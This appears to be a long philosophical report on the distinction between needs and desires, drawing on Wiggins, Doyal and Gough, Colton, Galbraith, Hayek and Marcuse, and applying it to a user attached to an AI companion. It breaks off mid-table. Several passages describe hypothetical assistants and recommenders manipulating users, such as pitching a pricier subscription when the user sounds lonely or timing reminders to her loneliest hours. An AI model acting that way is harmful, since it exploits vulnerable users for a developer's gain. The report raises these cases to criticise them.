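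Wiggins called needs "vital" only if they are bad to leave unmet, entrenched and scarcely substitutable, and he thought these were the needs that matter morally. Insulin and sleep clearly qualify, but a video feed does not, even for someone who would be annoyed to lose it. Companionship qualifies if isolation does as much damage as the table suggests, which is a question for psychological studies. If a user says she needs the feed to unwind, Wiggins's reply to the planners applies to her as well. She may well need rest or recreation, but the feed is only one of many ways to get it.

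Other philosophers draw a similar line under different names. *Basic needs in normative contexts*, a 2021 survey of this literature, reports that most writers treat a basic need as an absolute need distinguished by how serious the harm of going without it is and by the kind of necessity with which that harm follows. Many of these writers include clothing, learning and aspects of health that have nothing to do with survival, so the harm can be serious without being fatal.

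The grades matter because Wiggins held that it is unjust to sacrifice one citizen's vital needs to satisfy the mere desires of a larger number. Suppose that a feed designed to keep people watching costs a small share of its users their sleep, night after night, and that millions of others enjoy it. Under this principle, their enjoyment can't justify the lost sleep, however many of them there are. If the principle protected every need, it would forbid almost everything, since nearly any decision leaves someone without something they slightly need. Brandon thinks that this moves the argument to which needs are vital, and that people will dispute that just as fiercely. He is right about the dispute, but arguing about which needs are vital is still better than adding up how much everyone enjoys the feed.

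### Health and autonomy

Wiggins explained how to recognise a need but did not supply a list. Len Doyal and Ian Gough tried to derive one in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991). They began with serious harm, which they understood as a significant impairment in a person's pursuit of her goals. Because goals vary, they asked what anybody must have to pursue any goals at all. A nun, a nurse and a fisherman all pursue theirs by taking part in a form of life that they share with other people. To take part without impairment, each of them must have a body that works well enough and a mind that can deliberate and choose. Doyal and Gough concluded that everyone has two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, by which they meant this mental competence rather than independence from other people.

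On this theory, health and autonomy matter because of what people can do with them. That may seem to make every need instrumental, but people keep these needs when their goals change. Once the arsonist gives up arson, he no longer needs a match, but he will still need his health for almost anything he takes up next. The theory therefore suits a world in which software changes people's goals. A recommender might turn a student who wanted to be a doctor into one who wants to be a streamer, but she would still need to be healthy and able to think clearly to get anywhere.

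People who adapt their goals to a loss are a harder case. A man who can no longer leave his bed might come to want only what he can do from it, and then nothing impairs his pursuit of his goals. Doyal and Gough can still say that he has an unmet need because their test is whether a person could take part in any form of life, and he could not take part in most. But the standard is then a view about what a human being ought to be able to do, whereas the definition of serious harm first suggested that it was the person's own goals.

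Health and autonomy are too general to guide anyone who runs a clinic or regulates an app. Doyal and Gough therefore used findings from social science to identify intermediate needs, which connect the two basic ones to things that people can measure. These are:

- nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, and appropriate health care
- a work environment and a physical environment free of hazards
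- security in childhood, physical security and economic security
- significant primary relationships
- appropriate education
- safe birth control and safe child-bearing.

By this account, Ana needs significant primary relationships because people without them tend to lose health or autonomy. If research showed that they lost neither, such relationships would have to come off the list of needs. She doesn't need the assistant, though someone could ask whether her attachment to it amounts to a relationship of the right kind. The theory also implies that the assistant would harm her if it damaged her ability to deliberate and choose, even if she had plenty of friends. But the bar for autonomy is low. Most people who watch more videos than they would like are still mentally competent, so the need for autonomy won't protect them from much ordinary persuasion.

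In *A Theory of Human Need*, her review of the book, Kate Soper describes a difficulty for any theory of this kind. The more abstractly a philosopher states a universal need, the fewer people will disagree, but the less the statement helps anyone decide what to provide. Hardly anyone would deny that Ana needs her health, but the developer learns nothing from hearing it. The list of intermediate needs is more useful but easier to dispute.

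### Four social roles

David Braybrooke defined basic needs by four roles that people in a society normally fill: citizen, parent, householder and worker. Something is a basic need if a person could not carry out these roles without it, whether or not she wants all four. Ana may not want children, but on Braybrooke's account she still needs whatever would make parenthood a real choice for her.

To build his list, he examined several that others had proposed and kept the common elements that people require for the four roles over the course of a life. It includes:

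- a life-supporting relation to the environment
- whatever is indispensable to keeping the body intact, such as food, water, exercise and periodic rest
- companionship, social acceptance and recognition
- education
- sexual activity
- recreation
- freedom from harassment, including from being continually frightened.

Braybrooke distinguished course-of-life needs, which people have whatever their projects, from adventitious needs, which they have only because of a particular project. If Ana takes up the guitar, her need for a guitar is adventitious.

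Braybrooke would count more things as needs of Ana's than Doyal and Gough do. His list includes recreation and recognition as separate needs. An assistant could plausibly supply some recreation, though it is less clear that it could supply recognition. Companionship is on both lists, but the role test supports it less strongly than one might expect. Ana could go to work, vote and pay her rent on time for years without having any friends. Perhaps she would do these things less well, or would find it hard to raise a child. But if she managed all four roles, Braybrooke would have to say either that she didn't need company or that his test was incomplete.

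Like both lists, Wiggins's definition, applied in the obvious way, implies that Ana needs company but not tonight's session. This agreement would be more reassuring if the lists were independent, but Braybrooke drew his from earlier ones, and all three approaches start from roughly the same idea of what people cannot do without.

### Colton's objections and his replacement

Russ Colton, an independent scholar, agrees that to need something is, roughly, to require it to avoid harm, but he argues that Wiggins misdescribed the requirement. Anyone who woke up in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt, with a dangerously cold night ahead, would say that they needed warm clothes. They would say the same of a large campfire, or of a dune buggy to drive to safety. By Wiggins's definition they need none of these, because they could survive with one of the others instead, and all they need is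 something that will either keep them warm or get them out.

The definition also counts as needs some things that people don't need. Suppose a man has a painful but worthwhile dental appointment tomorrow. He will be unharmed tomorrow only if he skips it. Wiggins required only that this be true at some time, so his definition implies that the man needs to skip the appointment. It also implies that everyone needs every animal born a thousand years from now to be identical to itself, because this holds in every possible future, including every future in which anyone is unharmed. Colton objects mainly that nobody is better off for it, whereas meeting a need should always make things better in some way than not meeting it.

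Colton replaces the survey of all realistic futures with a comparison of two. Keep the past as it actually was, and ask how the person's life would go from now on with x and how it would go without x. She needs x if:

1. for some stretch of time, her life would be less unsatisfactory with x than without it, and
2. her life from now on would be better in total with x than without it.

"Unsatisfactory" means below some minimum quality of life, and Colton's formula works wherever one sets the minimum. Suppose a woman feels an hour-long headache coming on. A painkiller would make that hour less unsatisfactory and do her no harm later, so she needs one, even though the rest of her life will be good either way. The dental patient doesn't need to skip his appointment, because skipping it would make his life worse overall. An extra luxury on an already good day isn't a need, because the day isn't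 unsatisfactory without it. Drinking to forget one's troubles may not be a need either, since it can make an evening less unsatisfactory but life worse overall.

Colton is less dismissive of Ana's assistant than Wiggins is. Suppose that one evening nobody else is free, and Ana will be miserable if she has no one to talk to. A session with the assistant would improve her evening, and if it has no ill effects afterwards, then on Colton's account she needs it. Colton would add that she needs it only as opposed to nothing, and not as opposed to dinner with a colleague, in the way that someone in the desert needs a green dune buggy when there is no other vehicle for miles. A developer who says that its users need its product may therefore be right, but this may be because they have few alternatives.

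If the sessions lead Ana to turn down dinners until the invitations stop, they are more like the drinking. But she might not be able to tell from any single evening, because one more session may do her good and almost no harm, while a year of them leaves her with no friends. Colton's test applies to whichever event one chooses, and each session could count as something she needs while the whole year of sessions does not, so someone has to apply the test to the year.

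### Needs for protection against risk

People also need protection from things that may never happen to them. Colton imagines a bomb that has a 70 per cent chance of going off soon because of random atomic decay. Anyone nearby needs to keep away from it. But in some realistic futures a person walks up to it unharmed, so Wiggins's definition implies that they don't need to keep away. Colton's own comparison of two lives doesn't handle the case either, because nobody can be certain that going near the bomb would make a person's life worse.

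His solution is to compare expected values. The expected value of a day is the sum of the values it might have, each multiplied by its chance. If a day on which the bomb injures you is worth −100 and an ordinary day is worth 10, the expected value of a day near the bomb is 0.7 × (−100) + 0.3 × 10, or −67. The expected value of a day elsewhere is 10. If keeping away also raises the expected value of the rest of your life, you need to keep away, even if the bomb would not have gone off.

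For someone to need a future event x, it must also be highly probable now that x will make this kind of difference when the time comes. On Saturday, a patient needs to get up early on Monday because doing so will very probably get her to a medical appointment. If the clinic cancels on Sunday, she no longer needs to get up early, although her wishes have not changed.

This version suits products that harm some users and not others. A teenager could need protection from a feed that has a substantial chance of ruining his sleep, even if it turns out not to. But Colton treats ignorance differently from chance. Suppose you drink one of two cups of water and then learn that one of them contained a deadly poison. If you drank the clean one, you were never in danger, and Colton holds that you need an antidote only because you have the goal of improving your prospects. This complicates the case for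 precautions against an app whose effects nobody has measured, because if the app is in fact harmless, the need for precautions depends on what people want.

### What counts as harm

Apart from that case, these accounts support the conclusion that changing a desire does not by itself change a need. If Ana came to want her sessions twice as much, and nothing else in her life changed, she would still need company, sleep and her health, for the same reasons. If she stopped wanting to go to dinners, she would need company just as much as before, so a theory of needs can explain what is wrong with her situation even then.

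Sometimes a new desire brings a new harm. Harry Frankfurt recognised needs that come from desires a person cannot get rid of, such as an addiction, and thought that leaving these needs unmet also harms people. In Parfit's example, an addict needs his morning injection because his craving will become very painful if it goes unsatisfied for an hour. He would not need the injection if the craving were equally strong but never harmed him.

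The conclusion does depend on measuring harm by something other than satisfied desires. Colton deliberately leaves open whether a good life consists in flourishing, pleasure or something else. A philosopher who thinks it consists in getting what one wants could accept both of his conditions. Then, if Ana wanted her sessions twice as much, a night without one would be worse for her, and her needs would have changed along with her desires. Wiggins's definition has the same gap because he never said exactly what harm is. Doyal and Gough take it to be impaired participation in a form of life, and Braybrooke takes it to be the inability to perform four roles. These are reasonable standards, but someone who believes that welfare consists in satisfied desires will ask why either condition harms a person who doesn't mind it, and comparing possible futures won't answer that.

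People also disagree about how well a life has to go before nothing is lacking. Colton thinks that ordinary speech sets the level fairly high. You might ask a friend what she needs if she says her life is fair or minimally decent, but not if she says it is going well. Other philosophers set the level lower, and David Miller ties it to the norms of the society a person lives in. Adam Smith had already counted as a necessity anything that custom makes it indecent for respectable people, even of the lowest rank, to be without. Wiggins quoted Smith with approval, and added that an abdicated king in Lear's position needed a retinue of a hundred knights, although no one needs one simply as a human being.

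The range of realistic futures can change as well. At present Ana could spend the evening in a café or join a choir, so she can avoid harm without the assistant. If enough people in her city came to prefer staying in with their own assistants, the cafés would close and the choirs would fold. There would then be fewer realistic futures in which she avoids harm without an assistant, and eventually there might be none. At that point she would need the assistant by Wiggins's definition because other people's desires had changed, even if her own had not.

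## The case that the line between needs and desires cannot be drawn

If Ana could come to need an assistant because her neighbours prefer to stay in with theirs, a sceptic may doubt that needs were ever very different from desires. Some philosophers and economists argue that people only need things for a purpose, so the purpose is all that matters. Others point out that former luxuries, such as central heating, are now considered necessities, or that producers create many of the wants they satisfy. Still others accept that needs are real but deny that they take priority over what people want. These arguments have different conclusions, so someone can accept one and reject the rest.

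### Needing things for a purpose

When someone claims to need something, it seems that one can always ask what for. Brian Barry, Alan White and Antony Flew all concluded that a claim of need tacitly refers to some further end. On this view, "Ana needs company" is short for "Ana needs company in order to do or be something else." McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, quotes Flew's examples of needing food and drink to stay alive and healthy, and needing a lift to get to Manchester in the morning. Barry thought that even when the end is obvious, such as someone's health, the only interesting questions are about the end. If he was right, a needs baseline is a list of approved ends, and anyone who prefers other ends can ignore it.

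Wiggins's reply relies on his absolute sense of "need", which already includes the purpose of avoiding harm. If a nurse says in this sense that a patient needs fluids, she means that the patient will be harmed without them, so a listener who asks "what for?" cannot supply some other purpose.

Guy Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, doubts that "needs" has two meanings. He compares it with "must", using an analysis by the linguist Angelika Kratzer. Roughly, a sentence with "must" describes what happens in every possible situation that meets some standard, such as morality or the laws of nature, and the context supplies the standard. Fletcher treats "needs" in the same way, as having one meaning and a standard that varies. "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" means that she has 2,383 delegates in every possible situation where everyone follows the election rules and she wins.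 He thinks "Hillary needs water" plausibly means that she has water in every possible situation where she avoids harm.

This counts against Wiggins's claim about meaning, but most of his reply still holds, since avoiding harm can still be the standard people have in mind when they talk about what a patient or a hungry child needs. Fletcher concludes that some needs do matter especially. He denies only that need is a fundamental moral idea, because people could say the same things by talking about harm. Barry was right to that extent, but this barely affects a needs baseline, because a regulator could drop the word "need" and set the same minimum by specifying the level below which people suffer harm.

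Ashley Shaw (2023), in *The Necessity of 'Need'*, defends something closer to Wiggins's view by looking at how people use "need" as a noun. An evil king can announce that Tom needs to be executed, but it would be odd for him to say that Tom has a need to be executed. To explain this, Shaw proposes that "has a need" refers to what is necessary given something about Tom himself, usually his welfare. But a strong enough desire can take the place of welfare. It sounds wrong to say that Tom has a need for plastic surgery if he merely dislikes his nose, but it begins to sound right if he has been obsessed with it for years. These are Shaw's own judgements, and other speakers may disagree. If Shaw is correct, though, a company that made a desire strong enough could lead its customers to say they have a need for its product without misusing the word, even if going without it would do them no harm.

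McLeod has a better answer to Barry because it doesn't depend on what the word means. He grants that every need is for something, but denies that this has to be somebody's purpose. A tomato plant needs water or it will die, and its death would be an outcome even if no gardener cared about the plant and the plant had no aims of its own. McLeod argues that his opponents tend to miss this difference between outcomes and purposes. They notice that one can always ask what a need is for and conclude that every need depends on someone's goal, often treating this as too obvious to require an argument.

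Per-Erik Liss, who shared Barry's view, accepted its implication that a man who doesn't want food, because he intends to starve himself to death, does not need food. Most people would say he needs it and is refusing it. Flew could avoid this result because he let needs depend on hypothetical and ideal desires as well as actual ones, and the man might want food if he were thinking clearly. But the more Flew idealises these desires, so that everyone ends up wanting to be healthy, the less his view differs from one on which needs depend on harm.

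### Refrigerators and central heating

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists refrigeration, central heating, television sets, computers and the internet among things that people once regarded as wants and now widely regard as needs. Some people therefore suspect that a need is just a desire whose satisfaction society has come to expect. If so, a needs baseline would rise whenever enough people got used to something, and a company could raise it by selling more of its product.

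The distinction between needs and satisfiers explains much of the list. People have always needed safe food and warmth in winter. Refrigerators are a recent way to keep food safe, and central heating has replaced the fire in the grate. In both cases, only the usual satisfier has changed. Someone who lives above a daily market and has a cold pantry may still manage well without a refrigerator.

People have also had needs that nobody expected society to meet. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C long before anyone had heard of it. And people can expect things they don't need, as wedding guests expect cake. So a need can't be just a desire that society expects to satisfy, even if the two often go together.

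But some changes do more than replace one satisfier with another. Before dialysis machines existed, a patient with failing kidneys could not have needed dialysis in Wiggins's sense, because no realistic future included it. Now many such patients do need it. The general need for health has not changed, but other people have acquired a new and expensive way of meeting it, and perhaps a duty to provide it. This worries critics who think medical needs could absorb unlimited resources, since researchers will keep inventing treatments. But the change doesn't support the view that needs are desires, because the patients wanted to live just as much before the machine existed.

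The internet is a harder case. If employers accept only online applications, a woman looking for work needs an internet connection. Her general need for a livelihood is the same as her grandmother's, but she now needs this particular satisfier because employers have stopped accepting alternatives, such as applying by mail. A defender of needs can explain how that happened but has to admit that something has changed.

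Sometimes other people's expectations cause the harm. David Miller holds that a person suffers harm if she can't live a minimally decent life in her own society. He therefore distinguishes basic needs, which people have in any society, from societal needs, which people have only in some. Food is a basic need, and literacy is a societal need wherever technology is advanced. Suppose a boy is the only child in his class without a phone, and the others leave him out because they arrange everything by phone. A defender of the distinction can call the phone a satisfier of his need for social acceptance, which is on Braybrooke's list. But almost anything could become a satisfier of that need if enough people insisted on it, so this reply keeps the distinction by counting as needed whatever other people happen to expect.

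Miller answers that needs can vary between societies and still be objective. Whether the other children exclude the boy is a matter of fact, and he could be wrong about it. He might be desperate for a phone that would make no difference to his friendships, or indifferent to one that would. This seems right, but this kind of baseline will move as a society changes, and its defenders shouldn't claim that it is fixed. Television was perhaps never a need in this sense, though many people came to call it one, because most of them could have found other recreation and kept their friends.

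### Wants that production creates

Galbraith's view of advertising, which Stigler and Becker opposed, was part of a larger argument that wants cannot be urgent if the process that satisfies them also creates them. He made this argument in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his 1958 book *The Affluent Society*. Production can create wants passively, as when one family buys a new car and the neighbours then want one too, or actively, through advertising and salesmanship. Galbraith compared economists who ignore this to a humanitarian who keeps asking passers-by to fund hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is knocking people down with his car to keep the beds full.

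Galbraith called this the dependence effect. He concluded that a product has no urgency of its own if people want it only because of efforts to make them want it. More production may therefore leave people no better off, since it creates wants as well as satisfying them.

Galbraith himself separated needs from desires, though his argument may seem to show that they are hard to separate. He wrote that a hungry man need never be told of his need for food, and that advertisers can persuade only people who are far removed from physical want. He was arguing against economists who treat every want as equally urgent, and defenders of a needs baseline disagree with those economists too.

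People often have to be persuaded to want things they badly need. A man with high blood pressure, for example, may feel well and start taking his tablets only after a campaign by the health service. This is a problem for Galbraith's way of recognising needs, because he took the fact that advertisers can create a want to show that it isn't very urgent. Hunger doesn't make people immune to other influences either. Friedrich Hayek recalled that some Europeans used to go without enough food to dress respectably.

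Hayek agreed in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, his 1961 reply to Galbraith, that most wants come from outside the person who has them. He thought that, apart from food, shelter and sex, people learn to want things by seeing others enjoy them. But he denied that this makes the wants unimportant. Nobody is born wanting to read Jane Austen, and nobody could have wanted to before she wrote her novels. Schools deliberately give pupils a taste for literature, sometimes with writers' help. If Galbraith's argument were sound, all this literature would have little value.

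This is a decisive reply to Galbraith's general argument, because the origin of a want does not settle how much it matters. Third Bit's *Manufacturing Preferences*, a blog post sympathetic to Galbraith, describes a less attractive example. The publicist Edward Bernays, working for a tobacco company, hired women to walk down Fifth Avenue smoking cigarettes on Easter Sunday 1929, so that smoking in public would look like an act of feminist defiance. A taste for cigarettes and a taste for Austen can both come from people with something to sell, but smoking causes cancer.

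Hayek also challenges anyone who defends needs. He thought that very few needs are absolute, meaning that they don't depend on other people's example and that meeting them is indispensable for survival. If only those count, the baseline will be food, shelter and little else. But his definition combines two conditions, and a need can meet one without the other. A child may learn to want friends from watching other children, and still come to harm without any. Hayek's own example of underfed Europeans illustrates the same distinction in reverse, because they gave up things they needed. He wrote that their choices did not show that the needs they sacrificed were unimportant, and defenders of needs would agree.

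### True and false needs

In *One-Dimensional Man*, Herbert Marcuse (1964) distinguished what people must have from what they only seem to need, partly by where the need comes from. He called a need false if particular social interests impose it on people in order to repress them, and if it perpetuates toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. He thought most people's needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest were false in this sense. People may delight in satisfying these needs and identify with them completely, but for Marcuse they remain products of a society that depends on repression. He held that only vital needs have an unqualified claim to satisfaction, and he listed these as nourishment, clothing and lodging at the level a culture can attain.

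Marcuse's "false needs" are mostly desires in this report's sense. His account handles the blood pressure tablets better than Galbraith's does, because it calls a desire false only if it also does damage. But then it is unclear how much a desire's origin matters. Suppose Ana wants to relax with the assistant because it was advertised to tired people as a way to unwind. If the evenings leave her rested and no lonelier, it seems perverse to call her desire false because it came from an advertisement. If they leave her isolated, that is a reason for concern, and it would be even if she had thought of the idea herself.

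Marcuse can reply that people may not notice the damage done to them. He feared that contented people would lose the ability to recognise what was wrong with their society, and so would never ask for anything better. This may be true, but it makes his theory hard to test. He counted people's satisfaction as a possible effect of manipulation, and if their dissatisfaction can be explained the same way, nothing they report could count against his theory.

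He wrote that individuals must ultimately decide for themselves which of their needs are true, but only when they are free to give their own answer. While others manipulate them, their answer is not their own. Yet he also thought no tribunal could justly decide for them. This leaves vital needs as a fairly firm minimum, with no acceptable judge for anything beyond them.

In the 1980s, Nancy Fraser treated the problem as one of politics rather than false consciousness. She argued that people contest what needs are and who may interpret them. Few people deny that homeless people need shelter, but those who run welfare agencies and those who sleep on the street may disagree about whether that means a bed for the night, a permanent home, or jobs and affordable rents that make it possible to keep one. A list of needs that mentions only shelter hides this disagreement.

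Fraser's argument makes it hard to treat a list of needs as a neutral scientific finding, but it doesn't show that all interpretations are equally good. If a city offers homeless people dormitory beds and half of the people fall ill there, the city has interpreted their need badly, whatever officials or residents thought beforehand. Interpretation makes the most difference when the effects on people are unclear or several ways of meeting a need would work, and in those cases it also matters most who gets to speak.

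### When people prefer something to what they need

None of this shows that needs should take priority. Griffin thought that his scholars should judge for themselves how to weigh exercise equipment against a bigger library, since their welfare is at issue. This is easy to accept if they are all healthy. It is harder to accept if some of them have weak hearts and know they will probably fall seriously ill without exercise, but still want the library.

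Even then, it would be high-handed for the university to force the equipment on them. But a risk can still be important after people decide to run it. If the scholars later fall ill, the hospital should not treat them less urgently because they voted for books. And if the scholars with healthy hearts outvote the others, the majority's love of reading doesn't obviously justify the harm to the minority. Griffin's argument is strongest when the same people have both the need and the desire.

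Fletcher gives another reason not to let every need outrank every want. In Fletcher's example, Felipe is living a flourishing life when he contracts an illness that will give him moderate pain for long periods and reduce his ability to pursue his projects. It seems true that he needs a transplant, even though he won't die or lose his ability to run his own life, and may never fall below any minimum a government would set. If needs extend down to painkillers for a headache, as Fletcher and Colton both allow, it would be absurd to put all of them ahead of somebody's life's work.

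A utilitarian who measures welfare by satisfied desires goes further and sees no difference in principle between a need and an equally strong desire. That doesn't follow from Griffin's case or Felipe's. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that objections of this kind often assume that needs must either trump everything else or have no special force, when their weight could vary with the resources available and the burden on those who would have to meet them. The seriousness of the harm should matter too, as it did for Wiggins. Calling something a need therefore doesn't settle whether it comes first, and there is no sharp point at which a need becomes serious enough for a baseline. But people can still distinguish clear cases, just as they can tell a scalding bath from a lukewarm one even though there is no exact temperature at which a bath becomes too hot.

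### Influence tailored to one person

Hayek conceded in 1961 that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. That concession matters more now than it did then. Hayek denied that any producer could have such control, because each producer's efforts compete with everyone else's and consumers can still choose between the different offers. Even if each consumer heard from only one producer, Hayek thought the much more powerful example of other consumers would soon offset that producer's pressure.

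A poster for a new detergent fits this description well. Everyone on the street sees it alongside posters for rival brands, and a neighbour who has tried the detergent can say that it ruined her curtains. But Ana's assistant might learn that she is most open to suggestion late at night, and mention a more expensive subscription whenever she sounds lonely. No competitor or neighbour would be there to respond. A recommender can also weaken the safeguard that other consumers provide, because it chooses which of them she hears from. If the people in her feed all seem to love a product, their example adds to the pressure instead of offsetting it.

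This is a reason to doubt Hayek's reply, but it doesn't prove that Galbraith was right. Ana still has a sister and colleagues, and she can try a rival assistant. *Manufacturing Preferences* argues that recommenders construct preferences, so what people want after an evening of scrolling is partly a product of what the system showed them. That is plausible, but the post gives no measurements, and Galbraith's conclusion depends on how large the effect is and whether it lasts. Hayek's point about literature also still holds, because a love of poetry is no less worth having when a good tutor instills it through lessons tailored to one pupil.

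If tailored influence turned out to be very powerful, it would mainly undermine the practice of judging welfare by preferences. People's needs could stay the same, but it would become harder to learn from people how they want those needs met or whether their lives are going well. Marcuse's problem about whose answer to trust and Fraser's question about who interprets needs are therefore more pressing when a system can adapt to each person's doubts. Ana may work out what is missing from her life by talking with the assistant, whose developer has a financial interest in one of the possible answers.

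Griffin's argument becomes weaker when an AI system has shaped the scholars' preference. Others should defer to the scholars because their preference is well informed and comes from their aims as scholars. Suppose a company selling library databases gave each of them an AI research assistant that spent months playing on that person's fear of falling behind. Their wish for the extension would then be a less reliable guide to what matters in their lives. It might still be correct, and outsiders could easily misjudge it, but the scholars' preference alone would no longer settle much.

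Tailoring makes less difference to the argument from refrigerators and central heating, which concerns what a whole society expects. If only Ana comes to expect a nightly session, no employer will turn her away for missing one, though she may rely on it in ways that would make losing it harmful. Tailoring makes no difference to whether needs depend on purposes. If Flew was right to tie needs to wants, a developer who changed Ana's wants could also change her needs. That possibility makes it more important whether Flew was right, but it doesn't support his view, and the tomato plant is still evidence against it.

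## The case for correcting preferences instead of listing needs

Griffin's scholars deserved deference because they understood what they were choosing and chose it for their own reasons. This suggests a general theory on which welfare still consists in getting what one wants, except for wants that depend on ignorance, mistakes or manipulation. Ana's wish for tonight's session with the assistant might be one of these exceptions, and if so, satisfying it does her no good. Nobody has to tell her that she needs friends, because the theory corrects her preferences by standards she probably already accepts, since few people want to be misled.

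Defenders of correcting preferences disagree about how to identify the wants that count. Some ask what the person would want if better informed, some discard particular choices as mistakes, some look at how a desire came about, and some ask whether the person approves of having it.

### Fuller information

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences. A person's true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The man who mistook a sugar tablet for an antibiotic truly prefers an antibiotic, so a preference theory can explain why the tablet does him no good.

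The philosopher Peter Railton asked a slightly different question, which is what a fully informed version of you would want your actual self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If he knew, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids. Railton's change matters because being informed changes what is useful to you. A fully informed Ana would have no use for a book about companion apps, since she would already know its contents, but she might want the actual Ana to read it.

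If Ana prefers the assistant because she wrongly thinks her colleagues invite her to dinner out of pity, her preference fails this test. It passes if she would still prefer the assistant after learning why they invite her, how the developer trained the assistant, and how other users were doing after a year. But nobody has all this information, so someone has to guess what an informed Ana would want, and the developer has a reason to guess in its own favour. Ana may also be unable to appreciate some of the facts without living through them, such as what it is like to have had a close friend for thirty years.

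*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes targeting informed preferences as a partial solution for AI systems. A system could try to infer what someone would want if they knew more or thought harder about what they value. This makes sense when people change their minds because they have learned something. But people's values also drift, and sometimes people deliberately take up a new way of life. In such cases, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so more information won't show which to follow.

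### Choices made in error

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a test that doesn't require imagining a fully informed person. They start from people's actual choices and record the circumstances of each one, such as the order in which the options appeared. Roughly, one option counts as better for someone than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. If her choices conflict, an economist can discard those that rest on an identifiable mistake. For example, an American in London might look left and step in front of a car coming from the right. That choice doesn't show that he preferred being hit to waiting, because he didn't know the car was coming.

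Suppose Ana accepts dinner invitations that arrive in the morning but declines those that arrive in the evening, while she is talking to the assistant. Her choices conflict, so they don't show whether she prefers to go. If she misread the evening invitations because the app's notifications covered them, an economist could discard those refusals. If she was only tired, it is much less clear that she made a mistake, and discarding her evening choices would favor her morning choices without a clear reason.

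The test also becomes less useful as a system's influence grows. After a year, Ana might decline every invitation at any time of day. Her choices would then be consistent, and an economist would have no conflict to resolve.

### Where a desire came from

Another way to filter desires is to discount those with the wrong kind of history, as Elster did with the fox who stopped wanting the grapes. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) cites philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities for the manipulator's own ends. They discuss a leaked Facebook strategy document about identifying when young people feel stressed, useless or like a failure, information the company could use to target advertisements at them. If the developer of Ana's app worked out that she is loneliest on Sunday nights and sent her reminders then, her wish to open the app would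 fail this test. The same wish would probably pass if it came from her sister's recommendation.

People get most of their desires from others, as Hayek pointed out, so the test has to separate good influences from bad ones. One way is to ask whether the desire would survive if the person learned how she acquired it. People who love Austen because a teacher made them read her rarely mind finding this out, but Ana might well mind about the Sunday reminders. However, this test makes the person's approval decisive, so the history of a desire matters only because of what she would think of it.

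### Approval on reflection

Brown uses Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. On this account, people are authentic partly to the extent that they act on desires they endorse. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, and who wishes she were a painter, is inauthentic even if she does her job well. Authenticity also requires self-understanding, since people can't act on the desires they endorse without some idea of what these are.

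Brown argues that recommenders are badly placed to serve endorsed desires because they rely on behaviour. Suppose a man scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it. He may think such videos are a waste of time but have found this one eye-catching, or he may have watched it because he hated it. Or perhaps his spouse started talking to him and he wasn't watching at all. The recommender records twelve seconds in each case. Brown reproduces a simplified formula for the score that a social media platform might give each post, where P stands for probability:

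*Value = P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected viewing time − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)*

The last three terms show that platforms don't pursue engagement alone. But no term represents whether the user wants to be someone who watches this sort of thing, and many people apparently don't. In an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song that Brown cites, participants could set hard-to-override limits on their own screen time. Although they weren't paid to do so, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by an average of 22 minutes a day.

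Recommenders can also help people understand themselves. Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman, who notices that his feed has a lot of LGBTQ+ content and begins to think about a part of himself he had neglected. But Hao can't tell why he sees these posts, and he may see them only because he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many LGBTQ+ residents. In another example, Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, concludes that she behaves like one, and cuts back contact with her conservative relatives. If the posts appeared because of where she lives, she has distanced herself from her family for no good reason.

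Brown therefore recommends systems that take instructions from users and explain their suggestions. Both features would help, though many users ignore the controls that platforms already provide. Users with complete control might also never see the unexpected content that made Hao think.

A more serious difficulty is that people may have no settled view to consult. Brown accepts that people form some of their endorsed desires only when someone asks. The lawyer might start wanting to be a painter after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Similarly, Ana might reach one view if her sister asks whether this is how she wants to spend her thirties, and another if the assistant asks whether it feels good to have someone who listens.

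### Standards for an assistant's role

Developers can't put every user through these tests every evening. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers instead train AI systems to meet standards suited to each system's social role, and that everyone with a stake in a system help negotiate its standards. They point out that developers already do part of this. The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually judge how helpful, truthful or harmless an answer is, which can differ from how much they would enjoy reading it.

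For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant. It wouldn't claim to be certain about what someone wants, or pretend to know the answer to a hard choice that is that person's to make. It would sometimes put a person's values ahead of an immediate request. It would leave those values free to change through exploration, reflection or even drift, but would not manipulate them. If Ana had told a good assistant that she wanted to make friends, it might remind her about Thursday's dinner when she asked for a long session.

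This is a sensible account of how an assistant should behave, and it avoids having to decide which version of Ana is the real one. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow values to change only in normatively acceptable ways, and they say it is not obvious how to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. A role can also have standards unrelated to preferences. Most people would expect a good carer to notice that a patient had stopped eating, even if the patient didn't want her to, and they might expect the same of a companion.

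Anthropic applies a test of reflective approval in the constitution it published in January 2026 to describe how its assistant, Claude, should behave. The test is whether a person would endorse relying on Claude if they reflected on it. A programmer who lets an assistant write routine code probably would. Ana might endorse leaning on an assistant during her first month in the city but not for years afterwards. Someone still has to predict what she would approve of on reflection, since she may never do that reflection.

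### Limits on how preferences develop

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) assume that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and propose five constraints on that influence. They describe preferences as having layers, from passing wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values.

| Constraint | What it requires | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
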